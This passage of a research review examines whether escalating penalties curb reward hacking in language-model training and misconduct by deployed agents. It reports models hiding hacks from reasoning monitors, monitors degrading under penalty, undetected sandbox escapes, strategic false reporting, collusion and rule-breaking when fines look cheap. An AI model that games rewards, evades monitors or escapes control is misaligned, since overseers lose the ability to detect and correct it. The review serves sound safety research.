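Hacking returned because the model earned too little reward from honest solutions, though someone keeping a record would see a repeat offender with a better method. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi never went back to hacking, although Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They also limited how many correct rollouts each update could learn from, in steps from 50 down to 10, and hacking returned sooner under tighter limits. Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. If a hack returns because the tasks are too hard, easier tasks may do more good than a heavier penalty, and they don't increase the damage from false alarms.

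A temporary drop in hacking is also poor evidence that a penalty has worked. In these runs, hacking subsided for about 15 steps because an early version of the hack had failed. If a trainer had introduced a penalty at step 10, the penalty would have seemed effective until step 25.

Wu and Tang also tested penalties, using a monitor that scores how strongly the model's internal states resemble those for taking a shortcut. If a rollout looks more like a shortcut than the average for its group, their better method multiplies its reward by

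1 − α·s

where s lies between 0.5 and 1 and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 1, Phi hacked on 84% of test problems. At α = 2 the figure was 25%, and stronger penalties brought little further improvement. The formula suggests why. Take a successful hack with s at 0.7. At α = 1 it keeps 30% of its 3.5 points, or 1.05, which is still twice what an honest failure earns for compiling. At α = 2, no rollout that the monitor marks can earn more than zero.

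At that strength, Phi solved 12% of held-out problems, compared with 1.2% when nothing discouraged hacking and 15.2% when training had no loophole. In another version of the method, which subtracts a fixed amount instead of a share of the reward, coding accuracy peaked at α = 2 and was lower at α = 5. Wu and Tang attribute the drop to deductions from legitimate solutions.

### Penalising a habit for as long as it recurs

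A penalty can also persist without growing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tests this with a method called Dynalize, on tasks where the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent rollouts, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and can add one new penalty to a list. A judge checks every rollout against the whole list and deducts 0.5 for each habit it finds. A penalty leaves the list only when the sampled rollouts no longer trigger it, and it can return to the list if the habit reappears.

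The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps, once as a counsellor and once as a story writer, and measured quality with separate benchmarks. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Task and method | Best score during training | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
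| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the quality of the responses fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, quality held up much better and peaked higher. Two other judges that weren't used to write the penalties also scored its counselling well above the alternative.

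Constant penalties controlled these habits but did not eliminate all of them. In counselling, rare habits disappeared within a few steps and their penalties lapsed. The most common ones, such as asking several questions at once, persisted at low rates until the end, so their penalties stayed in force. By then, over 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one of these habits, with more than four per reply on average. Dynalize reduced the average to fewer than two. Whether a heavier penalty would have removed the rest is unknown, and removing them entirely may not be desirable. A counsellor is sometimes right to ask two questions at once, and this becomes a fault mainly when the model does it all the time.

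The weight of each penalty stayed at 0.5, but the total deduction for a habit may have grown. The counselling list gained a penalty for unrequested psychological explanations at step 25, one for short lectures on the same subject at step 102, and one for explaining why a technique works before proposing it at step 177. A single lecture could trigger all three and lose 1.5 points, up from 0.5 early in training. The method's check for duplicates should limit such stacking, but the study doesn't report how often it happened. The study also doesn't compare Dynalize with a fixed list of penalties, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of persistence from those of finding new habits.

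The researchers also tried to correct the reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 new examples built from the habits that Dynalize had found. The policy then exploited the new reward model through mostly different habits, and quality declined as before. Detailed knowledge of past hacks therefore gave little protection against new ones. An escalating penalty tied to a particular hack would have the same weakness, because each new hack would start at the lowest penalty.

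### What growth could add

These experiments give no reason to make a penalty grow if it is large enough from the start. Once hacking earned less reward than honest work, heavier penalties did not clearly reduce hacking further, and they made a flawed monitor much more harmful.

Increasing the penalty with each repeat could help a trainer who sets it too low at first, but the hacking habit can strengthen before the penalty is large enough, as it did in HACKTRACE's runs at λ = 0.5. Beigi and colleagues reduced hacking in models that had already learned it, so later correction is possible. Nobody has measured whether a model corrected late ends up as capable as one that faced an adequate penalty throughout.

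A better argument for adjusting a penalty during training is that the size needed can change. In the `run_tests()` environment, a deduction of 4.0 makes hacking earn less reward than honest failure if the monitor catches 90% of hacks. If the model's hacks become harder to spot and the monitor catches only 70%, the average hack earns 0.7 and the deduction has to exceed about 4.3. At 50%, it has to exceed 6. A count of past detections can't track this change, because it grows more slowly as the monitor gets worse. As with the multiplier, the trainer would need an independent estimate of how many hacks the monitor misses.

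A direct test of escalation would need at least three groups of runs. The first would keep the penalty weight λ at 2. The second would start λ at 0.5 and raise it with each batch of detections, up to 2. The third would raise λ on a fixed schedule with the same average weight as the second, to separate the effect of responding to repeats from the effect of a heavier penalty later in training. The runs would also have to last well beyond 120 steps, which were too few to show that a constant weight of 1 was enough.

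## Training experiments on whether penalties produce concealment

In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intent to hack, and it learned to keep hacking without revealing the intent.

Escalating penalties would be dangerous if heavier penalties generally made models hide their reward hacking. Later experiments suggest that this effect depends heavily on what the monitor reads, and that models also hide hacks when nobody penalises them. None of these experiments raised the penalty with each repeat.

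### The same penalty with different monitors

Jiang and colleagues also compared several monitors at a single penalty weight, λ = 10, in the coding environment where they varied the weight. One was a simple text detector, which scores the words and word pairs in the finished files, and another was HACKTRACE, which reads the model's internal states.

Each monitor's accuracy is measured by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen cheating solution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the model's own passing solutions, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheats. The share of passing solutions in training that cheated rose from 5.6% between steps 21 and 120 to 46% between steps 121 and 240. Under HACKTRACE, it fell from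 2.2% to 1.5%.

The next table adds other monitors at the same weight. The first two columns of figures come from new problems over steps 140 to 240, and the AUC comes from training over roughly the same steps. The HACKTRACE and self-report rows are for versions trained on more complete labels.

| What the monitor reads | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
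| Words in the finished files | 20% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 7 features of the finished code | 5% | 32% | 0.99 |
| 22 features of the finished code and tests | 1% | 33% | 0.98 |
| Internal states while writing (HACKTRACE) | 0.5% | 25% | 0.89 |
| Internal states after a question about honesty (self-report) | 1% | 29% | 0.91 |

The penalty weight was the same in every row, so the monitor must account for most of the difference. The monitor with 22 features used only the finished files and stayed just as effective, so reading internal states was not essential. A monitor probably stays effective longer in training if it relies on something a hack needs in order to work.

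The text detector's 20% is an average over seven runs, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 48%, and a few runs produced most of the cheating. Jiang and colleagues trained for at most 360 steps and warn that longer training or a stronger model might defeat their internal-state monitor sooner.

The text detector would have been a poor basis for an escalating penalty. Between steps 121 and 240, the model produced 344 cheating solutions that passed, and the detector scored 339 of them below 0.5. A trainer who counted an offence only at 0.5 or above would have counted five. HACKTRACE, which was not used in training these runs, flagged 96% of the 339. Raising λ by hand would probably have made things worse, because a detector with an AUC of 0.14 tends to penalise honest solutions more than cheats.

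### Whether a larger penalty causes more hiding

In the economic models of avoidance, offenders put more effort into hiding as the penalty rises. The runs by Jiang and colleagues allow a rough test because they used the same two monitors at several penalty weights. If heavier penalties caused more hiding, the AUC should be lower at higher weights.

| Monitor and weight | AUC up to step 240 | AUC up to step 360 |
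|---|---|---|
| HACKTRACE, λ = 0.5 | 1.00 | Not reported |
| HACKTRACE, λ = 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| HACKTRACE, λ = 10 | Not reported | 0.97 |
| Self-report, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Self-report, λ = 10 | Not reported | 0.92 |

Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 10 didn't lower the AUC of either monitor. The version of HACKTRACE trained on more complete labels did slightly worse under a heavier penalty, with an AUC of 1.00 at λ = 2 and 0.94 at λ = 10. A difference this small could easily be chance, because heavy penalties leave few cheating solutions to measure. The AUC at λ = 10 is based on only 36, and its interval runs from 0.79 to 1.00.

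Jiang and colleagues report the text detector, the monitor that failed, only at λ = 10. Their results therefore don't show whether it would have lasted longer under a milder penalty.

GRPO's arithmetic gives one reason why severity might matter less in training than in economic theory. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass by cheating, and the monitor gives them different scores. Each earns 1 − λψ. When GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, λ cancels out, leaving each cheat with

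(average ψ − ψ) ÷ standard deviation of ψ

When every attempt in a group cheats, training therefore favours the least suspicious cheat just as strongly at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 10. The size of λ matters only in groups that also contain honest or failed attempts, where a larger λ discourages cheating overall. A weak penalty can thus encourage hiding as much as a strong one does while leaving cheating worthwhile, which is a reason not to start an escalating schedule too low.

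That pressure doesn't always have a visible effect. Under HACKTRACE at λ = 0.5, nearly all passing solutions were still cheats late in training, yet the monitor's AUC was 1.00. Perhaps the model never tried a form of cheating that this monitor would miss, so training had no undetected cheating to reinforce.

### Monitors that lose accuracy during training

In their 2025 experiments with the `run_tests()` loophole, Wong and colleagues checked whether monitors became less accurate during training. In runs that ended in hacking, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. In the other runs, it fell or rose slightly. The researchers caution that they had too few runs to say whether the drop was related to the hacking or came from the model evading the monitor.

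Hacking exceeded 20% in only five of the runs with an intervention, and four of these used screening instead of a penalty. If the models learned to evade a monitor, they may have done so mostly without a penalty. Screening can teach evasion because the only hacks left for the model to learn from are those the monitor missed.

A monitor's accuracy can also fall because hacks become more common, even if they are no harder to detect. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of hacks and correctly clears 90% of honest work. It is right 89% of the time if 5% of rollouts are hacks, but only 78% if 60% are. A trainer would learn more by tracking the share of hacks the monitor catches.

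Even a fall in the share of hacks that a monitor catches doesn't show that a policy has started hiding them. Suppose a policy produces 90 crude hacks, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which it catches 10%. The monitor catches 82 of the 100. If a penalty then eliminates only the crude hacks, the monitor catches one of the remaining ten. The detection rate has fallen from 82% to 10%, but the policy hasn't started hiding anything, and the number of missed hacks has halved from 18 to 9. Iyengar's data on three-strikes offenders raise a similar problem.

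A rise in the number of missed hacks is therefore better evidence of concealment than a fall in the detection rate. The number of missed hacks did rise in the text-detector runs, because cheating became much more common and the detector missed nearly all of it.

### Hacks that models hide without a penalty

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming problems. The test software had three known flaws that a model could exploit to pass. A stricter checker blocked all three, but the researchers used it only to audit the results, so hacks earned full reward throughout the 500 training steps.

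In one set of runs, the prompts described the flaws and ranged from asking the model to exploit them to prohibiting it from doing so. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it. In their written reasoning, the models also often hid the hacks or disguised them as legitimate. The prohibitions were unenforced, like the warnings that Hawaii's probationers had learned to ignore, because a model that broke them still got the reward.

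In another set of runs, the prompt didn't mention hacking, and the models had learned about the flaws from documents earlier in training. A judge model read the reasoning behind each confirmed hack. In their reasoning, the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, while Llama and Gemma did so for nearly all of theirs. The reward included points for the format of the reasoning but none for its content, so the trainers had not punished candour or rewarded concealment.

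Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, deliberately rewarded the wrong behaviour in three tasks. They asked for answers below a word limit but rewarded longer ones, and asked for working code but rewarded solutions that failed some of the tests. In the third task, the model compared responses that people had rated equally good and received a higher reward for favouring those written by Gemini. Three models trained this way hacked in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct rewards.

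A monitor that read only the models' reasoning flagged just 18% of the hacks. A stronger monitor did somewhat better on two of the tasks and no better on the comparison task. Yan and Hewitt found that the reasoning stayed hard to monitor as hacking increased. Despite the paper's title, they don't report a drop in monitorability from a high starting point. Nobody had penalised anything in the reasoning, so the models had no obvious reason to hide their hacking, but the practical effect for a monitor is the same as if they had hidden it.

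The two researchers largely corrected this by having another model infer what the reward favoured from samples of rewarded and unrewarded responses, then adding its description to half of the training attempts. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacks, although the models still hacked in 79% of responses. It also raised more false alarms on models trained on the correct rewards, especially on the comparison task.

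Such an improvement would greatly reduce the penalty a trainer needs. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty has to exceed about 5.6 times the gain from a hack if the monitor catches 18% of hacks, but only about 1.2 times the gain if it catches 85%. But the monitor would rely on what the model reveals in its reasoning, and penalising the model for what it reveals could teach it to stop revealing it, as in the 2025 OpenAI study. Yan and Hewitt didn't add a penalty, so their experiment doesn't test this.

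### More capable models are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning revealed. This lack of control limits how well a model can hide a hack from a monitor that reads its reasoning, even if it has an incentive to.

The limit has since weakened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several properties that make models monitorable are declining. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than AISI had expected.

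The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although this is still difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this by telling the models what to leave out, so the result measures ability and doesn't show how often models hide things unprompted.

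AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments meant to restrict what a model can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

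These changes have causes other than punishment. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase its control over what it does write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

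If a trainer raises the penalty during a long run and the monitor starts to miss more hacks, the extra reinforcement learning alone might have caused the change. To tell whether escalation contributed, the trainer would need a second run of the same length with a constant penalty.

### Stopping, switching and hiding

When a trainer raises a penalty and the monitor flags fewer hacks, the model may have stopped hacking, switched to a different hack, or hidden the same one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 passing solutions are hacks of one kind, and the monitor flags 270 of them. After the penalty rises, the monitor flags 27. The table shows three explanations for the drop, assuming for simplicity that hacks always fail a set of hidden tests and honest solutions always pass them.

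| Situation | Flagged hacks | Solutions that fail hidden tests | Failures that use the original hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| The model mostly stopped | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| It mostly switched to another hack | 27 | 300 | 30 |
| It hid the original hack | 27 | 300 | 300 |

The number of flags is the same whether the model has stopped hacking, switched to a different hack, or is hiding the original one. Hidden tests show whether it has stopped, and if it hasn't, identifying the type of hack distinguishes the other two cases.

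Hidden tests also catch honest mistakes. In the HACKTRACE runs, about 40% of the honest solutions that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones, because the visible tests covered too few cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a judge model read each passing solution and sort it into categories, such as honest but wrong, or hard-coded to print the expected answers. With labels like these, a trainer could see one kind of hack decline while another grew.

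Hu and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a hack only if the code contains one of the three known exploits, passes the flawed tests and fails the stricter checker. This avoids counting honest mistakes, but it would miss a switch to any other exploit. A trainer looking for new hacks should therefore also inspect solutions that pass the visible tests, fail the hidden ones and contain no known exploit.

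Another useful check is a second monitor that never affects the reward. HACKTRACE served as this monitor in the text-detector runs and showed that the cheating had continued. Simple code-feature monitors would have worked too. The two that Jiang and colleagues tried scored 78% and 89% of the same 344 cheats above 0.5. The second monitor is no longer an independent check once a trainer penalises what it finds.

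How well the main monitor detects a switch to a new hack depends on the hack. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of HACKTRACE without examples of hard-coded answers, and it still detected them with an AUC of 0.99. When trained without examples of test tampering, HACKTRACE detected tampering with an AUC of only about 0.8. A model that switched from hard-coding to tampering could therefore seem to have improved more than it had.

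A hack can also spread to another agent. Hu and colleagues gave new agents ten passing solutions from an agent that had learned to hack. When the solutions came from one such agent, Claude Opus 4.7 used the hack in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 used it in fewer than 1%. If each agent has its own record, a copied hack starts again at the lowest penalty. Counting hacks across the whole system would reveal the spread.

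Finally, flags can disappear because the model has stopped attempting the task, as happened in the runs where most solutions were empty. To detect this, a trainer needs to report the share of attempts that pass without reward hacking alongside the number of flags.

### How escalation would respond

The experiments show that one monitor can fail under a constant heavy penalty and another can keep working under the same penalty. Economic models predict that a growing penalty would cause more concealment than a constant one, but the experiments' comparison across penalty weights neither confirms this nor rules it out.

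If a model has stopped hacking, an escalating penalty has nothing left to deter, though false alarms would keep raising it.

If each kind of hack had its own count, a model that switched to a new kind would start again at the lowest penalty. A single count for all hacks would carry the higher penalty over, but only if the monitor recognised the new hack.

If the model is hiding the original hack, a penalty that grows with each detection almost stops growing. In the text-detector runs, such a penalty would have counted five offences when the model had cheated 344 times. A multiplier that aims for a tolerated rate of hacking could even fall. The trainer could raise the penalty anyway after an audit found the hidden hacks, but the monitor that triggers it would still miss them, so the trainer has to replace or retrain the monitor first. Jiang and colleagues kept the cheating rate near 1% by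 using better monitors with the penalty weight still at 10.

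## Experiments with AI agents that carry a record

A deployed agent can read the penalty schedule before it acts, which a model in training usually can't. If the agent ignores the schedule, the platform can still restrict the agent's actions, much as prison confines offenders who weren't deterred by the threat of it.

### A reputation that falls faster with each false report

Ye and Steinhardt tested a penalty that grows each time an agent files a false report against another agent. They used three simulated environments. In one, marketing agents write social media posts and 64 simulated users vote for the ones they like. In another, chatbots compete in pairs to answer the same request. In the third, fishing agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and the stock can collapse if they take too many. Each environment has written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and each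 run lasts 15 rounds.

Half the agents in each run are bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some of these on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these environments. They prompted others to win at all costs, and in some versions hinted that the agents should misuse the reporting system or ordered them to.

In the simplest version, any report permanently removes the accused agent. The fine-tuned agents exploited this to remove competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Among the marketing agents and chatbots, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports, probably because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the rest. The false reports in the other two environments therefore look strategic, not just careless.

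Ye and Steinhardt then added a small language model to check reports, and gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + φ)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that turned out to be true, and φ is the penalty for its false ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3. If true and false reports count equally, φ is the number of false reports, f. If each false report counts k times as much as a true one, φ is k·f. Under escalation, the first false report adds k to φ, the second adds 2k and the third adds 3k, so φ is k·f(f + 1)/2.

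The table applies these rules to an agent with ten true and ten false reports, using k = 3.

| Rule | Penalty φ | Reputation | True reports needed to get back to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 12/23 = 0.52 | 20 |
| Fixed heavier weight | 30 | 12/43 = 0.28 | 60 |
| Escalating weight | 165 | 12/178 = 0.07 | 330 |

When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the checking model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent if it finds a clear violation. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a reputation of 0.07 would have to file about ten.

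Escalation is meant to stop agents from offsetting false reports with true ones. Under equal weights, an agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false and still end with its starting reputation. That number falls to 42 under the fixed heavier weight and to nine under escalation.

Honest agents make mistakes too, and the formula treats those the same way. If an honest agent is wrong in one report out of 20, its reputation settles at about 0.86 under the fixed heavier weight. Under escalation, it drops below 2/3 after about 120 reports and keeps falling towards zero. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to show this, but a platform that used the rule for months would gradually come to disregard its most active honest reporters.

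Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed rule-breakers without removing compliant agents, where a score of 1 is no better than chance. They compared the mechanisms in 12 settings, which combined three environments with four kinds of bad actor. The escalating rule scored higher than the equal-weight rule in ten of them. In another, the two nearly tied, with 3.25 for the escalating rule and 3.26 for the equal-weight rule. In the fishery with fine-tuned agents, the equal-weight rule scored much higher, at 7.65 against 4.47.

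This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of escalation, because the escalating rule also triples the penalty for the first false report. Ye and Steinhardt did not simulate the fixed heavier weight. They ran a version of the escalating rule with k = 1, in which the first false report carries the same penalty as under equal weights and only later ones carry a larger one. It scored higher than the equal-weight rule in six of the nine settings they tried. This is modest support for escalation, since the k = 1 figures come from four runs per setting instead of eight, and scores varied a lot between sets of runs. The total penalty was also larger than under equal weights.

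They also tried imposing the maximum penalty for a first offence, removing an agent from the platform as soon as the checking model rejected one of its reports. This rule did best in five settings, all with agents that had been given hints or orders to abuse the system. But with fine-tuned chatbots it scored 0.72, worse than chance, because it also removed good agents for a single mistaken report or an error by the checking model. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will have.

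These results don't show that the agents were deterred. Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents were removed, not whether agents lied less as their reputations fell. Under the escalating rule, a false report never gets the reporter removed. It only reduces the reporter's influence over what happens to others. The platform removes a bad agent when other agents report its violations. The rule would protect the other agents just as well even if a liar never noticed that its reputation had fallen.

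### Sanctions that one agent ignored

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested deterrence more directly in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They put ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, in a simulated town where the agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In the most informative of the four CoordX studies, named after the team's record-keeping protocol, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report led to a sanction. The sanctions didn't grow when an agent reoffended.

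Over ten runs, the town imposed 57 sanctions, 54 of them on one agent, Anchor, which was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". In the median case, a sanctioned agent offended again one game hour later, at about its next turn, since agents take one turn per game hour. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was instructed to create.

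The penalties were also too small to make crime unprofitable. The team roughly estimated that an offender gained 80 points of Influence, a score that affects an agent's pay, from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even when every true report led to a sanction, the expected loss was about 69 points. A sanction of more than about 240 points would have made the expected loss larger than the gain, and a penalty that doubled with each offence would have passed that level at the second.

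This probably wouldn't have stopped Anchor. In an earlier study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off all the effects of Influence, and crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If Anchor wasn't offending for the points, taking more of them away might not have mattered. An agent that hacks to get a higher score could respond differently, because the penalty would lower that score.

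The nine agents other than Anchor committed 28 crimes in the runs where proof depended on witnesses, and 11 in the runs where a signed record could prove every true report. These nine received only three sanctions, so the experience of punishment can't explain most of the difference. They may have committed fewer crimes in the signed-record runs because they read in their prompt that a reported crime is always proven. The numbers are small, but they fit the evidence from people that the certainty of punishment matters.

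Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A platform that relies on reports should therefore probably hide who filed them, especially if each report raises the offender's next penalty and so gives the offender more reason to retaliate.

Blocking worked far better than sanctions. When the software refused all four types of crime before they took effect, no crimes occurred in eight runs, although agents attempted 124, including 109 by Anchor. The blocking guaranteed this result, and it works only on actions that a rule can identify in advance. In another version, the software allowed a limited number of each type of crime. In one run, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Models could switch between types of hack in the same way on a platform that counts each type separately.

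The study's main weakness is that it tests deterrence mostly on one agent whose instructions rewarded conflict. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the technology they tested, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. They cite a simulation with the opposite result, *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes when they believed punishment was more severe. Whether sanctions deter an agent probably depends a great deal on the model and its prompt.

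### Rising fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used fines that rise with repetition. Two firms, each run by a language model, decide every round how much of two products to make. Prices fall as total output rises, so the firms can earn more if each leaves one product to the other. Language models often settle into this arrangement without communicating.

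A program checks for signs of such a division, for example one firm dominating a product. It starts with a warning. If the signs persist, it fines the firm 35% of the round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination can get a firm suspended from the market for several rounds. A firm that stays clean for two rounds earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. Warnings also expire.

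Each firm's prompt includes its current status every round. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini received a notice listing a penalty rate of 100% of profits, total payments of $3,028.20 and no clean rounds, along with advice to diversify. The agent therefore had all the information it needed to be deterred.

The team compared this system to no governance and to an unenforced written ban on collusion. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models.

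| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban only | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Warnings, rising fines and suspension | 5.6% | 24.4% |

This large drop occurred in all six combinations and shows that enforcement did much more than a written ban. But the study reports no condition with a constant fine, so we can't tell whether the fines had to rise. A flat fine of 75%, with the same notices and credits, might have worked as well. The team tested variations while choosing the design, including changes to the fines and to how long penalty levels lasted, but it doesn't report the results.

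The threat of a first penalty rarely deterred the firms. The system acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The first sanction in those runs took effect in about round five on average. Most of the improvement therefore came after enforcement began, or from notices the firms had read by then.

The fine also can't grow once it reaches 100% of profit, so a firm that already loses all its profit has no financial reason to avoid colluding more openly unless it expects suspension. The system denied 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough. The credits may have helped, since a firm at the top level could still gain by complying.

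Some of the measured improvement could also come from firms switching to a form of collusion that the score didn't capture. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by how concentrated and specialised production was, and the enforcement program monitored the same two things. Firms could have passed its checks by making both products while still limiting total output to keep prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that collusion did decline, but fines may account for part of that drop.

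### When a small first penalty backfires

The market's first step was a warning rather than a small fine, which may have been wise. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to choose a printer toner supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

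When the prompt stated the requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price the company would probably not have to pay, which made breaking the rule look worthwhile.

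The fines in this experiment were flat and the agents had no record, so it provides no direct evidence about repetition. But it suggests that announcing an escalating schedule with a low first penalty could lead some models to commit offences that a plain prohibition would have prevented. The doubling schedules discussed earlier have this problem at their lowest levels.

A larger fine didn't work equally well on every model either. In another version, the prompt said that using a certified supplier wasn't mandatory but that a fine of $7,200 was likely. Four models complied every time, while Gemini 3 Flash complied in 18% of trials. A platform that hosts many models can't assume that one schedule of fines will work for all of them.

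### Warnings, limits and hard stops

A platform can restrict an agent more after each offence, even if the restrictions don't deter it. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes escalating sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally a ban. Johnson argues that these sanctions can deter agents that remember them or have attentive operators, and that they limit the harm other agents can do.

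Suppose an agent performs 200 tasks a day and hacks 10% of them, or 20 tasks. Limiting it to 20 tasks a day reduces the hacks to two, even if the agent is just as inclined to hack as before. Suspending it prevents all hacks until the suspension ends. But the limit also reduces the agent's honest tasks from 180 a day to 18, and an agent that the monitor has wrongly flagged loses 90% of its work.

Escalation makes more sense for containment than for deterrence. A first flag is weak evidence that an agent will keep offending, so a heavy restriction would often fall on a harmless agent. Each further flag makes a lasting problem more likely and justifies a tighter limit. Polinsky and Rubinfeld make the same argument about hidden inclinations, except that here the platform doesn't need the agent to respond.

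Johnson's proposal gives more weight to serious violations such as coordinated manipulation, so formatting mistakes lead to a ban more slowly. It also distinguishes broken agents from hostile ones. If an agent makes random errors, which suggest a fault, the platform quarantines it, giving its votes less weight and putting its contributions in a low-priority queue. The errors count toward its record only if the operator fails to repair it in time. The design is sensible, but its sanctions are untested because the accompanying simulation never triggered them.

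Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested a hard stop in *AgentLTL*. Their software checks each action an agent proposes against written rules, such as completing one step before starting another. In one setting, the software blocks an action that breaks a rule and issues a warning, but lets the action through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In the other, it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Seven models did tasks that needed 2 to 50 actions and received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely they followed the procedure.

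| Setting | Average score across the seven models | Models that did better than with no enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.76 | Not applicable |
| Block and warn each time | 0.85 | 5 of 7 |
| End the run after three violations | 0.75 | 4 of 7 |

Six of the seven models did better when the response to violations stayed the same than when it escalated to a hard stop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.87 with the constant response and 0.53 with the escalating one. Agents also rarely persisted with an action after the software blocked it, which suggests that many violations were mistakes they could correct.

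This comparison is unfair to hard stops in one respect, because ending a run leaves the remaining steps undone and the score counts these as failures. For an agent that has tampered with its tests three times, an unfinished task may be the better outcome. But stopping can also do harm if an agent is halfway through moving money or changing a database. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that it may sometimes be right to reverse the action or call in a person instead. A platform could let an agent reach a safe stopping point under close supervision before suspending the account.

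### Agents without memory

A record can deter an agent only if the agent has access to it. Many agents keep nothing from one session to the next, so a sanction today may have no effect on the same agent tomorrow. Even the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations had access to only the last five rounds. An agent that lost reputation in round two would have no information about the loss by round eight unless the platform supplied it again.

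Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues solved this by repeating each firm's status in every prompt. Johnson suggests a page that agents and their operators would be responsible for checking. Repeating the record in the prompt is more reliable, because an agent that has forgotten its sanction may have no reason to look up the record. The repetition can also change behaviour simply by reminding the agent that someone is watching.

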